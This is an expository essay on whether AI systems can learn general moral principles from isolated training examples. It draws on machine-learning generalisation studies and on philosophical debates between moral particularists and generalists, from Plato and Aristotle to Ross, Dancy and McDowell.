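# Whether isolated examples can teach AI systems general moral principles

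## What it means to learn a moral principle from examples

Developers teach AI systems values largely by example. They train a model on acts that people have judged right or wrong, pairs of answers with the preferred one marked, and records of good conduct, hoping it will behave well in situations that the examples do not cover. A moral principle is a general statement that explains why acts are right or wrong, guides choice, or does both. People dispute whether examples can teach such principles, partly because whether an act is right can depend on circumstances that an example leaves out.

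*Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (Jackson, Pettit and Smith, 2000) illustrates the difficulty with a case in which someone changes her verdict on a single act twice as she learns more about it. She first learns that the act involves breaking a promise and judges it wrong. She then learns that breaking the promise was necessary to save a life and decides that the act was right. When she finds out that many more people died as a result of the broken promise, she returns to her original verdict.

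Context here means the facts surrounding an act that can change its moral status: who did it, to whom, why, under what arrangements and after what history. An isolated example is a record that lacks some of the context on which its verdict depends. A short record need not be isolated. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) points out that people who come across an injured stranger in the street see at once that the injury matters and disregard the day of the week and the stranger's clothes. Leaving the day of the week out of a record of that encounter would not make the record isolated.

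Suppose the judge in the promise case had recorded each verdict in a notebook as she reached it. The entry "Broke a promise to save a life: right" would have a label she later rejected. The entry "Broke a promise: wrong" would have the label she finally endorsed, but it would omit the many deaths that led her to that final verdict. Someone checking the notebook only for wrong labels would not notice the omission.

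### Examples, training and new cases

The examples come in three forms. A judged case is a description of an act or situation with a moral verdict, such as "A man opens his flatmate's letters" labelled "wrong". A comparison is a record that a person preferred one option or answer to another, as when someone asks a chatbot to help turn down a wedding invitation, gets two drafts and clicks on the kinder one. A demonstration is a record of behaviour for the learner to imitate or infer goals from, such as a transcript of an experienced nurse talking to a frightened patient. All three can easily leave out context. The flatmate may be abroad and have asked the man to open the letters. The person who clicked on the kinder draft may have known that the bride was ill, and the nurse may have met the patient the day before.

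A language model is a program that takes in text and uses a very large set of adjustable numbers to assign probabilities to what comes next. To train it on the flatmate case, a developer feeds in the description, compares the model's output with the recorded verdict, and has an algorithm adjust the numbers slightly to make that verdict more probable. The developer repeats this over thousands of examples. Fine-tuning is further training of this sort, on a smaller, chosen set of data, for a model already trained on a huge body of general text.

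A model's earlier training matters because it gives the model background knowledge to bring to the examples. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 only on the distances and directions between known cities and a few places with made-up labels. One label, "City 50337", stood for Paris. No single training document revealed which place a label stood for, yet the models beat the baseline on questions about which country each place was in and what people ate there. Answering those questions required knowledge from their earlier training. A model trained on novels, court judgments and advice columns might likewise supply circumstances that a moral example lacks, though it might also supply the wrong ones.

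Generalisation means getting new cases right. The learner receives pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where each x is a description and each y a verdict, and arrives at a function f. Matching the verdicts in the training data, so that f(xᵢ) = yᵢ, shows little, because a lookup table could do the same. Researchers therefore hold some examples back from training and test whether f gives the right verdicts on them.

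How well a model handles new cases depends greatly on how much they differ from its training examples. Treutlein and colleagues trained models only on cities at least 2,000 km from the unknown place. The models' estimates were off by an average of 283 km on other cities in that range, and were worse on nearer cities, which were out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data. *MoralReason* (2025) treats moral training as a similar problem, in which a model has to apply a framework such as utilitarianism to scenarios outside its training distribution, and reports success. However, its 680 scenarios came with written reasoning for each framework, which provides much more information than a verdict alone.

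### What the learner may end up with

A model that gives the right verdict on the flatmate may only have memorised its examples. *MatheMagic* (2025) found a similar problem in mathematics. It fine-tuned a fairly small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on problems with altered rules, using 2,500 sets of eight examples for each alteration, and then tested the model on an alteration left out of the training. The model coped only where the new rule was exceptionally simple. It had picked up superficial patterns from the examples, not a general skill of working out rules. Larger models may well do better, but good marks on familiar cases would not show whether they had learned that skill.

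A reliable ability to judge new cases is worth much more, and it doesn't require being able to state a principle. People often can't state one. Psychologists speak of moral dumbfounding when someone makes a moral choice and then cannot justify it. *Effects of Money on Utilitarian and Deontological Inclinations in Moral Judgments* links this to Jonathan Haidt's view that moral judgment is fundamentally intuitive. Similarly, a speaker can just "see" that a sentence is ungrammatical, even if grammar has rules.

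People who can judge moral cases without stating a principle may still rely on principles implicitly. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Particularism*, Jonathan Dancy, the best-known critic of moral principles, sets out an argument that they must. Wrong acts are wrong because of their other features, so if good judges can get from those features to a verdict, they must have at least an implicit grasp of regularities that connect the two. Dancy replies that an experienced judge knows a range of ways in which a feature such as cruelty can matter, with no common core, much as a competent speaker can use "and" both in "two and two make four" and in scolding a child who is up in the middle of the night. A trained AI model's verdicts do follow from something regular, since the model is a finite set of numbers, but that doesn't settle whether anything in those billions of numbers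 counts as a principle.

"Reliable" is also ambiguous, because a learner can reliably predict what people will say about a moral question without reliably judging what is right. Kilov and colleagues compare this to arithmetic. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, and nobody would call it good at mathematics. Similarly, a model that matches the verdicts in its training data has shown only that it agrees with the people who supplied them.

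Current models do seem to have much of the ability to reason about moral questions. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar judges that they are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human, and that reasoning about single written cases is "either solved or solvable". He is more worried about coherence, meaning whether a model's judgments on different cases make sense together, and thinks that without it nobody can trust a model far from its training data. This is good evidence that machines can learn to make moral judgments, but weaker evidence that they can do so from isolated examples, since these models also learned from an enormous amount of ordinary text in which people give reasons, describe the full context and argue about principles.

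At its most demanding, learning a principle from examples means being able to put it into words. *Connecting the Dots* offers encouraging evidence that models can do this. Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned models on separate input-output pairs from 19 unnamed functions, with no examples of defining a function. The models could often write out the definition, such as "divide by 3 and round down", though they failed on some functions. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes a related finding by Betley and colleagues that is closer to conduct. Models trained only on examples of choosing the risky option could in some circumstances report that they were risky.

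So a model can sometimes infer a general statement from cases. But each function had an exact definition, and each pair contained all the information needed to determine the answer. The number 19 is enough to determine the result of dividing it by 3 and rounding down, whereas the fact that someone broke a promise is not enough to determine whether they acted wrongly.

*Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (2023) uses a method that can check whether a stated rule conveys a skill. A model writes a rule from some examples, and a separate interpreter with no access to those examples applies the rule to unseen ones. Anything the model understood but left out of the rule is lost. A moral rule such as "be kind unless there is good reason not to" would probably do badly on this test unless the interpreter already had good judgment. Stating a rule also doesn't guarantee acting on it. Lazar separates the ability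 to recognise and understand reasons from the disposition to act on them, and notes that someone can have either without the other.

### What counts as a principle

Philosophers distinguish between moral principles that serve as standards, which explain why acts are right or wrong, and those that serve as guides, which help people decide what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) illustrates the difference with the stock market. "Buy low and sell high" explains what success consists in but doesn't help an investor choose what to buy this morning. "Have a diversified portfolio" is more useful advice, though it explains success less well. Many utilitarians treat "maximise happiness" only as a standard and use rules of thumb for daily choices, while Kant seems to have meant the categorical imperative, his supreme moral law, to be both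 a standard and a guide.

The difference between learning a rule and learning the reason for it matters in practice for AI. A chatbot that has learned never to give out a stranger's address has a rule to follow. If it had also learned why giving out addresses is usually wrong, it could use that reason to help it decide what to do when a paramedic asks for one.

A generalisation about right and wrong can be true without being a moral principle. Most philosophers accept that two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. In theory, then, one could list every possible situation with its verdict, and the list would be a true universal statement about right and wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both defenders and critics of principles deny that such a list is a principle, because it would be a huge string of alternatives, full of irrelevant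 detail, and would explain nothing. By the same reasoning, a model's memorised verdicts do not amount to a principle, however many there are.

If "promises ought to be kept" has no exceptions, then every act of breaking a promise is wrong overall, and a single promise that someone must break to save a life refutes the principle. Philosophers have two main ways of weakening such a principle, and Knoks's *Moral Principles* builds formal models of both. A contributory principle holds only that breaking a promise counts against an act. Whether the act is wrong overall then depends on what else is at stake. There may be nothing to weigh against the promise, breaking it may save a life, or breaking it may save one life while keeping it would save many. The principle identifies one consideration but doesn't specify how to weigh it against the others. A hedged principle has a built-in exception clause,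 as in "lying is wrong unless something defeats the reason against it".

A hedge on a moral principle is worthless if it means only "except when it isn't". In *A Theory of Hedged Moral Principles*, Väyrynen tries to give the hedge content by asking why the feature in question is a reason at all. If lying is wrong because it undermines useful practices of trust, then lies in the board game Diplomacy, which is no fun unless the players lie a lot, are permissible exceptions as long as they don't damage trust outside the game. If lying is wrong because the other person is owed the truth, the same lies are permissible because the players agreed to a game of deceit. In both cases the exceptions follow from the explanation, so someone who understands the explanation can recognise a new exception without guessing.

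The two explanations disagree about other cases. An undiscoverable lie to a friend who has a right to the truth may do no harm to trust and still be wrong under the second explanation. A learner that has seen only verdicts on ordinary lies and on Diplomacy has no evidence about which explanation is correct, although it may fluently state that "lying is wrong, with exceptions".

### Four separate questions

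Whether isolated examples can teach moral principles depends on four questions, and answering one does little to answer the others.

The promise case makes it hard to deny that the moral status of an act depends to some extent on its context, but people disagree about how much. One view is that breaking a promise always counts against an act, though other considerations sometimes outweigh it. Holists about reasons think that a fact that counts against one act may be irrelevant to another, or even count in its favour.

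Generalists, who think that morality is best understood through principles, tend to expect any dependence to follow a pattern that a learner could pick up from a limited number of cases. Particularists deny that morality is best understood through principles, and many doubt that any finite set of principles could cover every case.

A learner can't use a pattern without the facts that the pattern depends on, so it also matters whether the recorded example includes them. Whoever writes up a case decides which facts to keep. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models and found that almost all of them used scenarios in which the experimenters had already picked out the morally relevant features. Only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information. These papers concern testing, but training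 on short written cases has the same weakness. Even if the writer keeps every fact that matters, the learner gets no practice in finding such facts or noticing that one is missing.

Finally, the learner may not pick the intended pattern, because several rules can fit the same examples. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, analyse models that learn to solve problems step by step with all the earlier working in view. Such a model can fit its training data by relying on text that is irrelevant to the current step, and this shortcut fails when that text changes. The correct rule was also available to the model, but a bias towards simple solutions favoured the shortcut. Their remedy is to hide everything outside the current step, which works because the hidden text in their problems doesn't affect the right answer. In a moral case, the surrounding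 facts may determine whether the act is right or wrong, so a developer who hid them to prevent shortcuts could end up producing isolated examples.

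## Why the justice of an act depends on its surroundings

Plato raised the problem of getting from examples to a principle in the 4th century BC, in the dialogue *Euthyphro*. Euthyphro, who claims exact knowledge of religious matters, has come to an Athenian court to prosecute his father for murder. A labourer on the family's farm had killed a servant in a drunken quarrel. Euthyphro's father tied the labourer up, threw him into a ditch and sent a messenger to Athens to ask what to do with him. The labourer died of cold and hunger before the messenger returned. Euthyphro's relatives think it impious for a son to prosecute his father, but Euthyphro thinks it pious.

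Socrates asks Euthyphro what piety is. Euthyphro answers that it is what he is doing now, prosecuting a wrongdoer even when the wrongdoer is his father. He supports this with the example of Zeus, who chained his own father. Socrates replies that many other acts are pious too. He wants the general idea that makes them all pious, so that he can judge anyone's conduct by it.

Euthyphro's answer is too narrow, and it doesn't identify which features of his act make it pious. Suppose someone recorded the prosecution and labelled it "pious". The reason for the label might be that the father had committed a crime, or that the victim was a poor man with nobody else to act for him. Only the first reason would support a woman prosecuting her brother for robbing a banker.

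This doesn't prove that nobody could work out what piety is from examples, since Socrates complains only that Euthyphro hasn't. Socrates also assumes that there is one idea to find. In the commentary *Fathers and Sons*, McAleer notices the same assumption about justice in Plato's *Republic*, that all just things share a single feature that makes them just. Particularists doubt that there is such a feature.

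Euthyphro later defines pious acts in general terms, as the ones that all the gods love. Socrates gets him to agree that the gods love these acts because they are pious. Being loved therefore can't be what makes them pious, even if the gods love every pious act and nothing else.

### The returned weapons

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates tests a rule instead of an example. Cephalus, an elderly merchant, says the main benefit of wealth is that it spares a good man from cheating people or dying in debt. Socrates takes this to suggest that justice is telling the truth and returning what one has received. He then imagines a man who is keeping a friend's weapons when the friend goes mad and demands them back. Socrates says everyone would agree that it would be unjust to return the weapons or to tell the friend nothing but the truth.

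The example damages the definition because returning a deposit was the ancient world's standard case of just conduct. Paul Shorey, who translated the dialogue, attributes this to the rarity of banks. A Greek father teaching justice by example might well have started with deposits.

As McAleer lays out the argument, if the definition is correct, then returning the weapons is just. Returning them isn't just, so the definition is incorrect. Cephalus could have insisted that returning the weapons is just after all, though McAleer finds this implausible, since most people are surer of particular moral judgments than of general principles. He could also have denied that the definition has this implication, or said that a definition of justice need only hold for the most part. Instead he agrees with Socrates and leaves to attend a sacrifice.

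His son Polemarchus then proposes that justice is giving each person what is due to him. Socrates asks whether the weapons aren't still, in a sense, due to their owner. Polemarchus admits that they are, so he redefines what is due to friends as good and not harm. This gives the right answer about the mad friend, but only by making what is due depend on the circumstances that the first definition left out. Anyone applying the new definition must first find out what would be good for the friend, which depends on his state of mind.

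Polemarchus's admission also raises the question of whether the friend's ownership still counts in favour of returning the weapons but is outweighed, or no longer counts at all. This question divided philosophers in the 20th century.

### Aristotle on law and perception

In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that rules about conduct are bound to fail sometimes, however carefully people write them. All law is universal, he says, but on some matters no universal statement is correct. A lawmaker who still has to write a general law writes one that is right in most cases, knowing that it will sometimes be wrong. Aristotle attributes these errors to the irregularity of human affairs, not to the law or the lawmaker.

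Aristotle calls this correction equity. When a case comes up that the lawmaker overlooked, an equitable judge decides it as the lawmaker would have if he had been there. Suppose a town bans vehicles from its park and an ambulance needs to reach someone who has collapsed there. The ban covers the ambulance, but an equitable judge would let it through, since the people who wrote the ban would not have wanted to keep it out. Aristotle compares such decisions to the lead ruler that builders used on Lesbos, which bent to fit the shape of the stone.

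The lawmaker's purpose limits the judge's freedom by guiding the correction. Someone who knew only the wording of the ban, or only which drivers the town had fined, would have much less guidance.

Even a rule with no mistakes in it needs judgment. Väyrynen's *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism* borrows a puzzle from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart about whether a Jeep that forms part of a war memorial counts as a vehicle under the same sort of ban. Socrates makes a similar point in the *Euthyphro* when he remarks that people in court argue about who did wrong, what they did and when, but nobody argues that the guilty should go free. Bailly comments in *Plato Class*, a set of teaching notes on the dialogue, that principles can't apply themselves.

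Aristotle thinks good judgment of this kind resembles perception. Book 2 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* describes virtue as hitting a mean between too much and too little. Anyone can get angry or give money away, but it is hard to do so toward the right person, to the right degree and at the right time. Finding the mean depends on perceiving the particular situation.

Many particularists admire Aristotle for these passages, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that scholars disagree about whether he was one himself. His remarks on law support a moderate position. He says that laws hold for the most part, so a learner who picked up the usual rule would usually be right and would make most of its mistakes in unusual cases.

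### Who has what, and how they got it

People also call distributions of wealth just or unjust. The political philosophers John Rawls and Robert Nozick disagreed sharply about distribution, but neither thought you could tell whether a distribution was just from a list of who owns what.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls wrote that a distribution "cannot be judged in isolation from the system of which it is the outcome". He illustrated this with gambling. If people freely make a series of fair bets and nobody cheats, the final distribution of money is fair, or at least not unfair, whatever it is. Someone who sees only the final piles of cash can't tell whether this happened, since a thief could have left the same piles. The players must actually have made the fair bets, and it isn't enough that such bets could have produced the same result.

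Rawls therefore applied his principles to a society's main institutions, such as its constitution, property law and economic system. One of these principles permits inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off. He held that if the institutions are just and people follow the rules, the resulting shares are just too.

Replying to Rawls in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick held that the justice of a distribution depends on its history: whether people first acquired their property justly, whether it then changed hands justly, and whether anyone has put right past injustices. "Whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just," he wrote. He contrasted this view with "current time-slice principles", under which justice depends only on who has what at a given moment. By such a principle, a world in which Ann has ten coins and Bob has five is exactly as just as one in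 which Bob has ten and Ann has five. Nozick thought almost nobody believes this. For example, people consider a murderer's crime when deciding whether it is just that he has very little in prison.

Nozick and Rawls would want different facts in the record. A complete history of every sale and gift might satisfy Nozick, but it would be no use to Rawls if it left out taxes, schools and the condition of the poor. Rawls could learn a great deal from a description of the institutions, but Nozick would still want to know whether the owner of a farm had inherited it from someone who stole it.

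Not every theory of justice supports their shared conclusion, however. Someone who thinks justice is simply equality of wealth can check for it in a snapshot. Nozick himself points out that a utilitarian who ranks distributions by total happiness is using a time-slice principle, so a snapshot might be enough for that utilitarian too, if it recorded how happy everyone was. Whether a record omits relevant context therefore depends partly on which theory of justice is correct, so whoever makes the record has to take a view on this, knowingly or not.

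### Ross's competing duties

Under the British philosopher W. D. Ross's classic account, the mad friend's ownership still counts. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), Ross listed several basic duties, which he called prima facie duties, including keeping promises, showing gratitude, making amends for past wrongs and not harming others. Each works like a contributory principle, in that it always counts but a stronger duty can override it. The man with the weapons has a duty to give them back and a much more important duty to prevent bloodshed.

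Ross later apologised for the name "prima facie duty". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that "prima facie" suggests something that looks like a duty at first but may turn out not to be one, as when someone seems to have a duty not to lie and then remembers she is playing a bluffing game. Ross meant a real duty that stays in force even when it is outweighed. Philosophers now usually call this a pro tanto duty. Väyrynen notes that an outweighed duty can still have effects, such as creating a duty to compensate someone. The man who keeps the weapons might owe his friend an explanation, and might have to return the weapons once his friend recovers.

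Ross saw little use in looking for principles without exceptions about what to do all things considered, and he offered no formula for settling conflicts between duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore describes him as a generalist about prima facie duties and a particularist about overall duty.

If Ross is right, someone who learns from a single case that breaking a promise counts against an act can rely on that in every other case, though she will still have to work out how much it counts.

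### Dancy's holism

Jonathan Dancy denies that even this much carries over from one case to the next. He is a holist about reasons, and he attributes the opposite view, atomism, to Ross and to the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare.

Let d(F, C) be +1 if a feature F counts in favour of an act in context C, −1 if it counts against the act, and 0 if it does neither. Atomism holds that if d is +1 or −1 for a feature in one context, it has the same value in every context where that feature is present. Holism holds that for any feature that is a reason in some context, there is a possible context in which d has a different value. Both views allow the strength of a reason to vary.

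Holism is about possible contexts, so it is compatible with a lot of regularity in actual ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some features might in fact count the same way in every case. A learner could see a million examples in which cruelty counted against an act, and holism could still be true.

In Dancy's best-known example, I borrow a book from you, then find out that you stole it from the library. Normally, having borrowed a book from you is a reason to return it to you. Dancy thinks that in this case I have no reason at all to give it back to you, rather than some reason that is outweighed by a stronger reason to take it to the library.

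The difference affects whether I owe you an apology. If I failed to return your own book because I had stopped to help an injured cyclist, I might owe you one. If the book was stolen and I took it back to the library, it would be odd to apologise to you for not returning it. On Dancy's view, I had a reason to return the book to you in the first case, but a stronger reason outweighed it, whereas in the second case the theft meant I had no reason to return it to you.

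Dancy distinguishes several ways a background fact can affect a reason. The table shows how they apply to the book and to a funny remark. The reason for making the remark is that it is funny.

| Role of the background fact | Borrowed book | Funny remark |
|---|---|---|
| Enabler: lets the reason count | The book was the lender's to lend | The listeners will appreciate the joke |
| Defeater: stops the reason from counting | The lender stole the book | The remark is also offensive |
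| Intensifier: strengthens the reason | It is the lender's only copy | The mood is too gloomy |
| Attenuator: weakens the reason | The lender has a spare copy | The listeners have heard a similar joke |

These background facts are supposed to allow other facts to count as reasons, without being reasons themselves. The remark's funniness is a point in its favour, while the listeners' sense of humour only allows that point to count.

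A feature that counts in favor of an act in one setting can also count against it in another. During a eulogy, a whispered remark may be worse for being funny, because the people nearby will laugh. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example from the bluffing game, where a statement's being a lie might be a reason to make it, since lying makes the game more exciting. Väyrynen mentions that giving someone pleasure usually makes an act better, but may not do so at all when the person is a sadist enjoying a victim's pain.

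A learner couldn't tell from a verdict alone whether a reason had been defeated or had lost to a stronger one. "He didn't return the book: right" fits both cases, but they would lead the learner to expect different things about the next borrowed book.

### From holism to particularism

Early particularists used holism to argue against moral principles, roughly as follows:

1. Any feature that is a reason for an act in one case could be no reason, or a reason against it, in another.
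2. If so, no general principle can capture what a feature contributes to making acts right or wrong.
3. If no principle can capture that, moral judgment does not depend on principles.
4. Therefore, moral judgment does not depend on principles.

Some philosophers reject the first premise, holism, because they think the holist's examples describe reasons incompletely. Jonathan Bennett, Roger Crisp, Brad Hooker and Joseph Raz have all proposed versions of this reply. Väyrynen illustrates it with a promise to fix someone's bike. The full reason to fix the bike is that I promised to, that I did so freely and knew what I was promising, that fixing the bike isn't wrong in itself, and so on. "Because I promised" is short for all of this. Similarly, my full reason for returning the book would be that I borrowed it from someone who had the right to lend it. If you stole the book before lending it to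 me, I never had that reason, so the theft couldn't have cancelled it.

Dancy answers that this confuses a reason with a condition it depends on. My promise is a reason to fix the bike, while the fact that nobody forced me to make it is only a condition for the promise to count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports another objection, by A. W. Price, that if a reason includes every relevant circumstance, the same reason will rarely occur twice, and it becomes doubtful whether people ever act for reasons. Someone returning a book, for example, is thinking "I borrowed this" and probably not about who owned it before.

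Neither side seems likely to win this argument by producing more cases. As Väyrynen says, the two sides disagree about what the reason is in each case, so each can describe a new example in its own terms. Dancy's distinction matches how people normally talk about reasons, but that is weak evidence about what reasons are.

The dispute makes very little difference to someone learning from examples. Whether the theft means that part of the whole reason is missing or is a defeater, the right verdict depends on whether the lender stole the book, so a record that doesn't mention the theft leaves out something the learner needs. Atomism would make isolated examples safer only if the unchanging reasons were simple ones like "he borrowed it", and the whole-reason reply saves atomism by denying that they are.

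Some atomists instead insist that lying counts against a move even in a bluffing game, but that the players' harmless fun outweighs it. Particularists object that this assumes what is in dispute. Other atomists make the feature more specific. They say that killing may vary in how it counts, but that killing a little girl just for fun always counts against an act. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dancy responds that there are too few true principles of this kind to cover much of morality.

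Crisp suggests distinguishing features like lying and killing from features like dishonesty and cruelty, which we describe in the language of virtue and vice. On his view, dishonesty always counts against an act, but lying does so only when it is dishonest, and a bluff in a card game isn't. Particularists reply that a spy can be too honest, and that an officer who is hard on soldiers before a battle may be cruel to be kind. These counterexamples are fairly weak. Being cruel to be kind could easily mean doing something that is bad in one way because it is better in another, as Ross would expect.

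Still, Crisp's reply leaves the learner with the same problem as Polemarchus's definition. Deciding whether a lie is dishonest already requires knowing whether the speaker was playing a game. If a person labels the examples "dishonest" or "not dishonest", that person has already done much of the moral reasoning, and the learner may never see it.

The argument's second premise is its weakest, because a principle can mention the circumstances that make a reason vary. In Väyrynen's unfinished example, having promised to do something is always a reason to do it, provided that the promise was informed and uncoerced, it requires nothing wrong, the other person hasn't released the promiser, and so on for anything else that matters. If someone could finish the list, the principle would have no exceptions. It would also be compatible with holism, since a promise would be a reason in some contexts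 and not in others.

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that some famous believers in principles already think this way. On their reading, Kant holds that the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favour only when the happiness and the means to it are consistent with the categorical imperative. Whether happiness is a reason then depends on the context, even though Kant's system is based on principles, so holism by itself doesn't rule out principles.

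Dancy, a particularist, argues that even if holism allows for principles, it would be a "cosmic accident" if reasons that vary so much fit any. Chappell (2005), in a review of Dancy's *Ethics without Principles*, uses similar reasoning to defend principles. Suppose that every act of killing an innocent person has a reason against it that nothing defeats. Either this is an astonishing fluke or there is an explanation for it, and the explanation will be a general rule about killing the innocent, which is a principle.

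Chappell also compares moral reasons to chloroform. Chloroform usually puts people to sleep, but mixed with certain other drugs it could have no effect or even act as a stimulant. Chemists don't conclude from this that there are no general truths about chloroform. If a doctor says a patient passed out because of chloroform, the explanation is satisfying because chloroform normally has that effect. If the doctor said the same of honey, we would want to know more. Dancy thinks context matters to explanation everywhere, so he needs to say why ethics should lack the generalisations that chemistry has.

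The strength of the "cosmic accident" argument depends on why features matter. On Väyrynen's account of hedged principles, exceptions have the same source as the rule, so they are not accidents. For example, inequality may be bad because it is unfair, in which case it is not bad when some people have less through their own free choice. If features just happen to matter in some places and not in others, with no such explanation, Dancy's suspicion looks much more reasonable.

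Selim Berker raised a problem for the third premise in 2007. If a formula could take all the reasons in a situation, with their directions, and give the correct verdict, particularists would be committed to a great many exceptionless principles. Berker therefore argues that they have to deny that anyone could write such a formula down in a finite space. But if there is no statable way in which what counts in favour adds up to a verdict, it is unclear what it means to say that a fact "counts in favour" of an act. The first premise relies on that idea of a reason. Berker has his critics too, but particularists do seem to need to explain how reasons produce verdicts.

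Dancy defines his view as the claim that moral judgment does not "depend on" principles. Chappell points out that, taken literally, this is obviously true, since people can make moral judgments without principles, just as they could type a novel with their elbows, so the interesting claim is that people can judge well without them.

### The weak claim and the strong claim

Some particularist claims aren't controversial. Chappell complains that particularists often accuse their opponents of denying truisms, such as that details matter, that moral insight depends on context and that people need judgment to apply rules. Elizabeth Anscombe, whom Chappell treats as the clearest example of a non-particularist, didn't even believe that every ethical question has a principle that settles it.

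So nearly everyone accepts the weak claim that the same kind of act can be just in some circumstances and unjust in others, and that a short description of the act may leave those circumstances out. The example of the mad friend's weapons is enough to show this. Ross and Dancy disagree about why the man should keep the weapons, but both would want to know that the friend had gone mad.

The strong claim is that no finite set of principles could capture how circumstances matter. If it is true, there is no complete set of principles for a learner to find, even if every example includes the missing facts. Most moral philosophers aren't particularists, as Väyrynen notes, though most would agree that the view deserves to be taken seriously. Holism doesn't establish the strong claim, because a principle can list enablers and defeaters if the list is finite. Particularists need to show that the list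 is endless, or that right acts are shapeless, meaning that they share no pattern anyone could state in purely descriptive terms. Generalists reply that if there were no such pattern, nobody could have learned to tell right from wrong.

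## Whether there is a learnable pattern behind right and wrong acts

Generalists and particularists agree that acts cannot differ morally without differing in some other way, a claim philosophers call supervenience. Let N(a) be the complete non-moral description of an act a, including its circumstances, history and effects, and let M(a) be its moral status. Supervenience then means that, for any two possible acts a and b, if N(a) = N(b), then M(a) = M(b). So some function maps each act's complete non-moral description to its moral status.

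Supervenience, the claim that two acts with the same complete non-moral description must have the same moral status, gives a learner almost no help. Two real acts always differ at least in who did them, when or where, so a learner can never use supervenience alone to infer the verdict on one from the verdict on the other. Listing every situation with its verdict would not help either, and neither side of the debate counts such a list as a principle. A list covering every combination of just thirty yes-or-no facts would have more than a billion entries, and someone who had memorised all but one could not work out the last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers who use supervenience to defend principles concede that they need further premises about language or knowledge.

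### The argument from learning

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith find such a premise in the way people learn moral words. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, sets out their argument, which goes roughly as follows:

1. People learn to use the word "right" from a finite number of examples.
2. They can then apply it correctly to new acts.
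3. The best explanation of this ability is that right acts have something in common that one could describe in non-moral terms, and that people have picked it up.
4. Therefore, right acts share a descriptive pattern and are not shapeless.

The third step is the controversial one. Jackson, Pettit and Smith don't claim that the pattern is simple or that anyone can state it. They compare "right" with "game". After seeing enough examples, people can tell whether an unfamiliar activity is a game, or at least that it is a borderline case, though few could define the word.

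Ludwig Wittgenstein had used games to make nearly the opposite point. He thought that no single feature is common to all games, and that only overlapping similarities connect them, like the resemblances between members of a family. Chess and tennis both have winners, while tennis and a child's game of throwing a ball against a wall both use a ball. If "right" is a family resemblance word too, the third step looks false.

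Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that overlapping similarities are themselves a pattern. If every game has at least one of the features F₁, F₂ and F₃, then all games share the property of having F₁ or F₂ or F₃. One objection is that such either-or properties are trivial, since all games also share the property of being chess or tennis or some other game on a complete list. Tsu grants that a list of features is less trivial than a list of games, but thinks that Jackson, Pettit and Smith still have to show that such a list of features exists.

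Acts that share only a family resemblance can still follow a pattern. Suppose an act is cruel if it has at least two of three features. One cruel act has the first and second, another has the second and third, and another has the first and third. No feature belongs to all of them, yet the rule is short and a learner could easily pick it up. To defeat the argument from learning, a particularist has to deny that there is any such rule, even a very complicated one.

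### Shapelessness and rule-following

The idea that there might be no rule at all comes from the philosopher John McDowell. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes the 1981 passage in which he points out that supervenience leaves this possibility open. However long a list of cruel acts someone compiles in non-moral language, that language may have no way to group exactly those acts together. Someone without the concept of cruelty would then have no reliable way to extend the list.

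Margaret Little thinks there is no way to say what cruel acts have in common without using the concept of cruelty. Kicking a dog, teasing someone who is easily hurt and forgetting to send a party invitation might all be cruel, but causing pain with a spinal tap would not be. Simon Kirchin gives an example in which the verdict keeps changing as details are added. It might be cruel not to share chocolate with a child who desperately wants some, but kind if the aim is to protect her teeth. If someone has just hurt her feelings, it might be kinder to share the chocolate after all. Kirchin suggests that such variations could continue indefinitely.

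McDowell explains how people learn moral words by drawing on Wittgenstein's remarks about following a rule. In Wittgenstein's example, a pupil learns to add 2 and correctly writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1,000. The pupil then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012 and thinks this continues the series in the same way. The earlier examples don't rule out this continuation. McDowell concludes that even in arithmetic, nobody can grasp a rule independently of the inclinations they acquired from their training. People continue the series alike because they share those inclinations.

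McDowell thinks people agree about new cases of cruelty because they share what Wittgenstein called a form of life, which includes their interests, their feelings and their sense of what is funny, what is outrageous and which things are alike. Tsu gives the example of an elderly man who puts on colourful costumes and dances for his aged parents. A Chinese observer would recognise this as filial piety. A foreigner might watch several such dances, notice what they have in common and still not understand why anyone calls them pious.

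The dancing shows that an outsider can need more than a few observations, but more descriptive information might still be enough. Someone could tell the foreigner what the dance means to the parents and what Chinese families expect of their children. If training makes people's reactions regular enough for them to agree about new acts, there is a regular connection between acts and verdicts, even if it depends on human psychology. A learner could in principle pick up that pattern, though it might explain no more than Euthyphro's discovery that the gods love all pious acts.

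McDowell need not deny this. As Tsu stresses, McDowell claims only that there need not be a pattern in the acts themselves, whereas Jackson, Pettit and Smith claim that there must be one. Tsu therefore thinks a coherent alternative explanation of moral competence is enough to undermine their argument, even if it doesn't prove that morality is shapeless.

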